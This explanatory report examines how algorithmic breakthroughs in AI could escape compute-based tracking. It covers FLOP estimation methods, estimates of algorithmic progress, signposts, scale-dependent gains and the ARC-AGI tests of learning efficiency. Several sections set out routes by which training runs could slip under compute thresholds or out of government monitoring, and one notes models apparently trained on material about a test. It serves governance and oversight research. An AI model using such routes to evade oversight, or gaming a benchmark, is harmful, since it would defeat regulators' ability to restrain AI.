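# Signs of algorithmic breakthroughs in AI that compute tracking would miss

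## What compute tracking measures and what it can miss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data, and every adjustment requires computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 FLOP and finds that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

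Compute tracking means following AI progress through chips, data centres and training compute. More training compute has regularly produced more capable models, and compute depends on physical things that an outsider can count. Better algorithms and data also drive progress, but they leave no comparable physical evidence. A new idea that delivered the same capability for a hundredth of the compute would be an algorithmic breakthrough, yet it might change none of the figures trackers collect. Detecting such a breakthrough early requires other evidence, such as tests of learning efficiency, benchmark trends, results from small training runs, research papers, the movement of researchers, legally required disclosures and developers' own measurements.

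### How analysts estimate training compute

Developers often do not publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data on AI models, describes two main ways to do this on its methods page, *Estimation*.

One method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. For the image model ImageGPT, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch used a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, assumed 30% utilisation and multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

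The alternative is to estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Passing one token (a word or fragment of a word) forward through a language model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once through 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch prefers this method where the figures exist, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

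The 90% confidence bounds on Epoch's compute estimates are a factor of 3 either way for the best estimates, 10 for the middling ones and 31 for the speculative ones. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reporting. A range of 31 either way spans a factor of nearly a thousand, which is wide enough to hide a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch can fall back on test scores. Its analysts fit curves of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then use the curves to estimate how much compute a model with the observed scores would normally need. These estimates fill gaps in a database but are useless for finding breakthroughs, because a model that scored well because of a new idea would be recorded as having used a lot of compute. Epoch advises leaving them out of any analysis of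 how compute relates to benchmark scores.

### Who does the tracking

Regulators set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Developers are responsible for counting the compute they use. Researchers rely on public databases. Epoch AI's Notable Models dataset records the type and number of chips used to train each model and the length of the training run. In April 2026, it also released an explorer showing which companies own the world's leading AI chips.

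Other observers watch data centres, for example by using a building's power supply to estimate how much computing it can do. On Epoch AI's assumptions about servers and cooling, one Nvidia H100 chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 draws around 140 megawatts, as much as a sizeable industrial plant. Tracking is easier because the chips are concentrated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. But a building's power supply does not show whether its chips are training a model, running one for customers or testing a new method.

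### Algorithmic progress and the compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

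1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and record its score, p.
2. Apply the new technique at the same compute C and record the higher score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters and some extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run.

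A gain of this kind is always specific to a particular test, so a claim that some technique is "worth 100×" means little unless the reader knows the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training a model on human preferences, produced a gain of more than 3,900× for following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks.

Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress average over many techniques and tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and modelled it as

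capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is the capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of algorithms and data. Comparing models within three families of Meta's LLaMA series isolates k, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ in size. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so each year a given capability needed about a sixth of the compute it had needed the year before.

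The weak point is k, which is in the denominator of an exponent and comes from three families of four models each. The estimate is 4× a year using the value of k for LLaMA 2 and 20× using the value for LLaMA 3.1. The full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×.

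Anson Ho, the first author, later surveyed the published estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He included post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, which earlier estimates mostly left out for lack of data. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of his earlier models had assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the model estimated because of this assumption. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, measured how fast the minimum training compute needed to reach each capability level fell, and one way of averaging the results gave about 60×.

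Some of the spread in estimates comes from how algorithmic progress is defined. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated time for compute requirements to halve can change tenfold depending on the performance level chosen. The estimate can also depend on whether one measures the compute old methods need to match new ones or the compute new methods need to match old ones. The size of the training run may matter too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of its extrapolated gains to two innovations that help more at larger scale.

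This uncertainty makes breakthroughs harder to recognize, because a breakthrough is a departure from the normal rate. A hundredfold gain amounts to about four years of ordinary progress at 3× a year, two and a half years at 6×, two years at 10× and little more than one year at 60×. Whether such a gain would be startling or fairly routine therefore depends on which rate is correct.

### A threshold of 10^25 FLOP

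Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP today and a compute threshold is set at the same figure. If the requirement falls by a factor of 6 each year, after two years it will be 10^25 divided by 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The other estimates of the rate give quite different answers.

| Source of estimate | Compute saving per year | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^23 |
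| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1–50× | 10^25 to 4 × 10^21 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10^23 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Now suppose a single idea brings a hundredfold gain. The requirement drops at once to 10^23 FLOP. An H100 delivers perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second after allowing for utilisation, so 100 of them would finish the job in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With the old method, the same 100 chips would have taken about eight years, and finishing in a month would have required 10,000 chips.

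Under Epoch's power assumptions, the small cluster draws about 140 kilowatts and the large one about 14 megawatts, so someone scanning for new data centres would not notice the small one.

The hundredfold step and two years of steady progress at 10× a year both lower the compute requirement to 10^23 FLOP. With steady progress, a regulator can see the requirement falling and revise the threshold on a schedule, but a single step makes the threshold out of date on the day someone has the idea.

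### How a breakthrough escapes

The example shows one way a training run can escape compute tracking, which is by using less compute than the threshold. Barnett expects even ordinary algorithmic progress to eventually bring training runs below it. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, but this makes tracking harder and more intrusive. In the extreme case he describes, a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model. A government would also have to learn of the algorithmic gain before it knew to lower the threshold.

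A training run of ordinary size can instead produce a model far more capable than its compute suggests. If a developer applies a hundredfold efficiency gain to a run of 10^26 FLOP, the result matches what the old method would have produced with 10^28. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs would take almost three years to reach that size. The run would cross every compute threshold, the developer would file whatever the law requires, and Epoch AI would add the run to its database, but nothing in the entry would look unusual. A leading company would probably use the gain this way, since it already has the chips and every reason to use a better method on all of them. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch, observed that models had already improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he attributed mainly to better data.

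Some techniques also improve capability by using more inference compute, which is the compute a trained model uses while answering or acting. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. This improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would have. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute used in the original training run, while the compute used to answer each problem rose 200-fold. A threshold on training compute would capture almost none of this added compute.

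Experiments also use compute. Epoch AI reported in a March 2026 newsletter that final training runs account for less than half of spending on research and development compute. The search for a new method can therefore use many chips without any single run being large enough to report.

The last of these three evades compute tracking the least. Barnett argues that if dangerous capability takes a great deal of inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Observers of data centres could still count the chips, but they would need other ways to find out what the chips were doing.

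A single breakthrough may take more than one of these routes. A developer might show that an idea works in a run of 10^23 FLOP, then apply it months later in a run of 10^26 FLOP. A warning would be most useful between the two runs.

### Signposts and five questions to put to them

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that should change one's estimate of whether a breakthrough has happened. The term comes from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended and forecasts based on past trends lost their value. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan depends, pick out those that could fail, and decide what evidence would show them failing. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of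 an assumption". In an example from Dewar's later book of the same title, someone who plans dinner on a restaurant patio assumes good weather, and the signpost is a morning forecast of rain, which comes early enough to move the table indoors.

Compute tracking relies on the assumption that capability rises with training compute at roughly the usual rate. Five questions help to judge any proposed sign that this assumption no longer holds. They draw on the conditions that Dewar and colleagues set for a good signpost.

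1. How much lead time does it give? Lead time is the interval between the sign becoming visible and the consequences one wants to prepare for. Dewar and colleagues compare the warning with the time that a response needs to take effect. If the warning is too short, planners should consider acting before it comes.
2. How often does it appear when no breakthrough has happened? This is the false-alarm rate. RAND's planners considered what would show that the United Nations was taking over from the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that one intervention, or even several, would leave the matter open.
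3. How often would a breakthrough happen without it? A sign may be reliable whenever it appears and still miss most of the cases that matter.
4. Who has access to it? The people making the plan are often badly placed to watch for the sign. Army planners needed the intelligence services to follow foreign technology. Much of the evidence on AI methods lies inside the companies.
5. How easily can someone game it? Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent and give the example of a military opponent who sends false messages. An AI developer could conceal a result to protect a lead, or exaggerate one to attract investors.

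False alarms are a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose a breakthrough happens in one year out of ten, and a sign appears in 80% of the years with a breakthrough and 20% of the years without one. Over a century, the sign would appear in 26 years, 18 of them without a breakthrough. Seeing the sign would therefore raise the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to about 31%, which would justify an investigation but hardly an expensive emergency measure. Dewar and colleagues expected most assumptions to need several signposts, partly to improve the chance of detecting an emerging threat and partly because an assumption can fail in more than one way.

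## Whether breakthroughs show up in small experiments

How much compute tracking misses depends on how much compute researchers use to discover an idea and check that it works, and on the amount at which the idea delivers most of its benefit. If both are small, trackers may see nothing. If discovery takes little compute but the benefit comes mainly in large runs, trackers will see those runs but not the new method. If discovering the idea takes large runs, only a few well-known companies can do it.

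Published research suggests that breakthroughs have usually taken little compute to discover, and that the largest known one became far more valuable as training runs grew. The evidence for both findings is limited, and at least one researcher expects a breakthrough that needs little compute at any stage.

### How much compute discovery takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is a model's main training run, in which it learns from a very large body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

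The total compute is often tiny. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At the speed assumed in the previous section, one H100 would run them in 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many innovations of this kind carry out the same calculation faster. Because the result is mathematically identical, researchers can check it without training a whole model. Testing such a method may still take many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for splitting training across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but needed hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s.

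Barnett then considered how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He thinks these figures overstate what a cap would prevent, because researchers could use their compute more carefully or run their chips for longer.

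Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the total FLOP used rose 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Under Epoch AI's power assumptions, such a cluster draws about 1.4 megawatts, which is still easy to overlook. The trend may exaggerate how much compute discovery requires, because researchers who have more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not the idea needs them.

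Barnett's totals understate the compute researchers used because they leave out failed experiments, early exploration and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models. The catalogue covers only pretraining and only open models, and the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep to themselves may have taken much more compute to find. It also counts a minor adjustment and the transformer as one innovation each, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The transformer's entry is probably a better guide to breakthroughs than the catalogue's average.

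### How the benefit changes with scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, sorts algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help small models and keep helping, perhaps more, as compute grows. Compute-dependent advances help only when there is a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even harm them. One example of a compute-dependent advance is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

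Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tested several techniques on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5×. Josephson puts the transformer's gain at 10–50× at large scale, and suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The experiment cannot confirm this division between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances, because a test at one model size cannot show how a gain changes with size. Josephson acknowledges that his team relied on earlier literature to classify the techniques.

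Tom Davidson objected that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to identify a promising compute-dependent method. But a hundred H100s running for a week perform only about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/400 of a 10^25 FLOP reporting threshold. So even if Josephson is right, a company could recognise a major breakthrough without a run that it had to report.

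Measuring how a gain changes with model size requires tests at several sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes such tests for the transformer and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on text from the same collection of web pages. They compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

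The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The transformer takes about 10^15 FLOP to reach the first loss, and Epoch AI places the second comparison at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A revised version of the paper raises the 6.3 figure to 7.9, so even the measured values are not settled.

The researchers also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four improvements that had become standard since 2017. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, and the difference hardly changed with scale. Unlike the change of architecture, these refinements did not alter the slope of the curve in these tests.

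Josephson treats the transformer as the leading compute-dependent advance, but by his definitions it is compute-independent, because it already had a sixfold advantage in very small models. A small experiment will detect a method like the transformer but may greatly underestimate its benefit, and it will miss a method that has no effect on small models.

### Why a steeper slope makes the gain grow

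Researchers often find that loss falls as a power of training compute. The calculation uses only the part of the loss above a floor that no amount of training can remove, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts at 1.9. Suppose that the old and new methods follow

old loss = A·C^−α

new loss = B·C^−β

where C is training compute, A and B are constants, and α and β set how fast the loss falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both curves are straight lines, with slopes −α and −β.

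As before, C′ is the compute the old method needs to match the new one at C. Setting the two losses equal gives A·C′^−α = B·C^−β. Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

gain = C′/C = (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the steeper slope, the exponent is positive and the gain increases with compute for as long as both lines stay straight.

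The two measured gains are enough to estimate the exponent for the transformer. Between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, compute rises 30-fold and the gain rises from 6.3× to 26×, a factor of about 4.1. The exponent is therefore log 4.1 / log 30, or about 0.42. From 3 × 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP, compute rises by a further factor of 3.3 million. Raising that factor to the power 0.42 and multiplying by 26 gives a gain of roughly 14,000×.

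This formula calculates the gain at a fixed compute for the new method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* formally defines the gain at a fixed compute for the old method, which gives much smaller numbers from the same two lines. The table shows both versions and treats each measured gain as a comparison at the transformer's compute.

| Training compute, C (FLOP) | Gain when the transformer uses C | Gain when the LSTM uses C |
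|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3× (measured) | 3.7× |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26× (measured) | 10× |
| 10^19 | 290× | 55× |
| 10^21 | 2,000× | 210× |
| 10^23 | 14,000× | 830× |

In the last row, a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, while an LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOP matches a transformer trained with 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Both comparisons come from the same pair of lines, so a gain quoted "at 10^23 FLOP" is ambiguous unless it is clear which method uses that compute.

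The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 21,400× at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It resembles the 14,000× partly by coincidence, because the researchers calculated it differently, fitting curves to all their best runs from 10^16 FLOP upwards and including improvements other than the change of architecture. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer trained under an early rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributes 846×, and a better rule contributes nearly 10×. Smaller improvements contribute the remaining factor of about 2.6. They include a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

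All the large figures depend on extending the lines far beyond the experiments. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, pointed out that the transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17, leaving five orders of magnitude between the data and the conclusion. The slopes might change in that range, and small errors grow quickly across it. If the second measured gain had been 20× instead of 26×, the two-point calculation would give about 3,300× at 10^23 FLOP instead of 14,000×. The tests are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models, but they give only a rough idea of how large it eventually becomes.

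### What small experiments miss and exaggerate

A method that improves faster with scale can look worse than the old one in small experiments. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10^15 FLOP, but its gain then grows at the same rate as the transformer's. It would match the old method at about 5 × 10^15 FLOP and be roughly a thousand times as efficient at 10^23. A researcher who tested it only at 10^15 FLOP would probably abandon it, but tests at several sizes would show the gap shrinking.

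Testing several model sizes can also mislead, as it did with the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues carefully measured trends in small experiments and recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. This misdirected developers for two years, until Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow as fast as model size, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Later researchers attributed the earlier error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had used. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the two rules are about equally efficient at 10^20 FLOP, but that the newer one is about ten times as efficient or more in the largest runs.

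Many innovations also look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when compute was limited, but with enough compute the models did best without any filtering.

Poor tuning of the old method is another source of false alarms. Every training run involves settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and a bad choice can make a method look worse than it is. Turning off dropout, a standard setting that randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By comparison, the two losses at which the researchers measured the transformer's advantage were 0.9 apart. They accept that tuning the LSTM more thoroughly might narrow the transformer's lead or even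 change its slope. They also found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later papers that compare it with others.

Combining refinements also often yields a smaller gain than separate experiments on each would suggest. Multiplying the individual gains from the post-2017 refinements predicted a combined improvement of about 3.4×, but the researchers measured 1.33×. A developer who combines several refinements with published gains of 1.5× or 2× may therefore get much less than the product of those gains.

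The evidence on which methods depend on scale is also changing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts as constant. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both suggest that the transformer is not the only method whose gains depend on scale.

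Much less is known about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Forethought expects the benefits of this training to depend on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds gets too few rewards to learn much. No published experiment has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, so the slope argument rests almost entirely on evidence from pretraining.

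### A breakthrough from a small group

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects the decisive breakthrough to come from outside language models. He defends a version of the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team with little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or months.

Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million broadly similar repeating units. He regards it as a single general-purpose learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into the genome, which limits how complicated that algorithm can be. Yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but the simulations based on them are still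 toy models. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, that nobody has found it, and that language models make up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

He guesses that a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train and run a system with human-level ability. The system would also learn a new job much as a person does, so its developers would not need long projects to collect data and adapt the system to each use. If he is right, observers could not detect the breakthrough by looking for a large computing cluster or a gradual spread through the economy.

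One objection is that such an algorithm would be so valuable that someone would already have found it. Byrnes accepts that highly profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but he gives wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. He also notes that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, may turn out to have a simple proof, even though there has long been a million-dollar prize for proving it. These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in a field that spends billions of dollars looking for such ideas.

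New technologies have also tended to start out weak and improve in public. One critic hopes that a system able to learn for itself would at first learn badly, giving people time to watch it improve. But judging by today's simulations of the cortex, an early version might look like just another toy, and its developers would have to recognise its promise before anyone else could.

Other critics doubt that so little hardware would be enough. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each corresponds to one parameter and takes one byte of memory, a model of the same size would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a consumer graphics card holds. The comparison may be wrong, since nobody knows how many parameters a connection is worth. Another critic estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000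 in 2025, so a small company could afford to try. The run would take about three months on 100 H100s and use only about 3% of a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

People also disagree about whether language models will get there first. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that they would plateau, and said he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. He still expected them to fall short of people in unfamiliar territory. In a later exchange, he argued that a model trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and get worse over time. A critic replied that AI agents could run experiments and have people review the results before anyone used them for training.

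Progress in language models doesn't settle whether there is a method that needs much less compute. Human brains are good evidence that one is possible, but they don't show how hard it is to find or how well it would run on computer chips. Byrnes has estimated that it is probably 5 to 25 years away. The scenario is plausible enough to plan for, but the case for it is much weaker than the evidence that transformers improve with scale.

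### Where to look for the first sign

If a breakthrough changes the slope in small models, the sign to look for is a slope that stays steeper than that of a properly tuned older method across several model sizes, in a result that another group has reproduced. A test run of 10^18 FLOP takes about 42 minutes on one H100, so a university or government laboratory could check any published method within days. The warning could come long before the largest gains, because those come only when a developer scales the method up. But if a company keeps the method secret, only its own staff can run the test.

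If the benefit appears only at large scale, the earliest reliable evidence is the first large run that uses the new method. The sign is a model that performs well above the old curve for its compute. Only a few companies can produce such a model, so observers know where to look, but they may see the sign only after the capability exists. A later discovery also brings a larger jump. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a clumsy version built in 2026 might beat the LSTM a hundredfold. Growth in compute would make such an idea both easier to find and more disruptive.

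In that case, limits on the size of training runs would be more effective than estimates of steady algorithmic progress suggest. Forethought uses the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to compare gains between 2017 and 2025. The gains are 21,400× when compute grows as it did, but only 155× when every run stays at 10^18 FLOP. Researchers could still discover new methods under such a limit, as Barnett's catalogue suggests, but they would benefit much less from them.

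If Byrnes is right, a breakthrough may come with almost no warning. The relevant work might be public, but it would look like hundreds of other experiments with small models, and investigating all of them would produce far more false alarms than discoveries. Governments would need to decide in advance who would assess an extraordinary claim from a small group, and what to do within weeks if it proved true.

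## Tests of how efficiently AI systems learn

One quick way to test an extraordinary claim from a small group is to measure the system's sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience it needs to learn a task to a given standard. People learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that language models train on. A system that needed as little data as people do would suggest a new method, even if its training run was too small to track and its developers kept the method secret.

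ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is the best-known test of how efficiently AI systems learn. Scores on it rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. The cause is still in dispute. Part of the rise came from the software around the models, and part may have come from practice on similar games, so it is hard to say how much came from better learning.

### Choosing what to watch

A test gives useful warning only if it measures something on which later progress depends. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to choose. They call the capabilities to watch "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. The method has three steps:

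1. Pick an event to anticipate and ask experts what stands in its way. Each limitation they name becomes a milestone.
2. Have experts arrange the milestones in a causal map, with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it helps make possible.
3. Pick out the milestones that open the way to many others, or that later progress cannot bypass. These are the canaries.

For example, to anticipate automated election manipulation, the organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns. If the interviewees said voters stop talking to bots that converse badly, linguists and machine learning researchers would map the language skills a convincing bot needs.

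Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields. They drew the map themselves, however, so it doesn't show what a group of experts would have agreed on. It produced three candidates:

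- **Variable binding and disentangled representations.** The system represents the separate features of a situation separately and can recombine them. On the map, grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation all depend on this.
- **Flexible memory.** The system stores, recognises and reuses knowledge, which should allow it to keep learning as new information arrives.
- **Positing unobservables.** The system uses concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

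AI systems now behave in ways that fit all three, at least in simple games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in notes written in a compact algebraic shorthand, and worked out rules and goals that nobody had told it. The evidence is weakest for memory, because some of that memory comes from software that stores and summarises the model's earlier work, and playing a game does not change the model's parameters.

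The canaries, or early warning signs, gave little usable warning because nobody had attached a test or a pass mark to them. Flexible memory, for example, has no clear date of arrival. Language models also became good at grammar and mathematics before researchers had established whether the models had disentangled representations, so it is unclear whether the map was right about which capabilities depend on which. Cremer and Whittlestone had warned that maps of vaguely defined events would be the least reliable, and that later milestones might follow a canary too quickly for anyone to act. They preferred to watch too many canaries rather than too few, which is sensible if a false alarm leads only to closer monitoring.

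### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A more precise starting point comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

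intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three terms against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of that solution the system already has at the start. Experience is the part it gains from training, excluding what it already had. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples. If the test cases closely resemble the training cases, the difficulty is near zero and success counts for very little. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so the formula can guide test design but can't be calculated exactly.

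Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of the same difficulty. One starts with 10% of the solution and gains 30% from experience, while the other starts with 60% and gains 20%. The first scores twice as high because its starting knowledge and experience total 40%, compared with 80% for the second. An observer who counts only experience during the test will wrongly rank the second system higher because it needed less.

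People also bring prior knowledge to a test. Rachit Dubey and colleagues reported in 2018 that players finished a simple video game in about two minutes, but needed more than 20 minutes after the researchers removed familiar cues. A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to limit what both already know.

### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet first tried to put the definition into practice in 2019, with ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, which the solver has to infer from a few example pairs. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. The official scores come from puzzles that developers cannot see.

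Scores on the test stayed low for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its latest test, the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more inference compute.

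ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. People take about 300 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 30 on the first test. The best contest entry of 2025 solved 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

ARC Prize suspects that developers trained their models on puzzles like those in its tests. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, it presented the puzzles as plain numbers. The model's reasoning referred to the correct colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor which number stood for which colour. This is good evidence that the training data included material about the test, but it doesn't show how much that material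 raised the score.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the goal and the rules by experimenting, then apply what it has learned in later, harder levels. ARC Prize built 135 games: 25 public, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

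### How ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with people

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, presented the new scoring rule as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. The rule counts actions, meaning moves that affect the game, and ignores any reasoning between them. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software, gives the score for each completed level as

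level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

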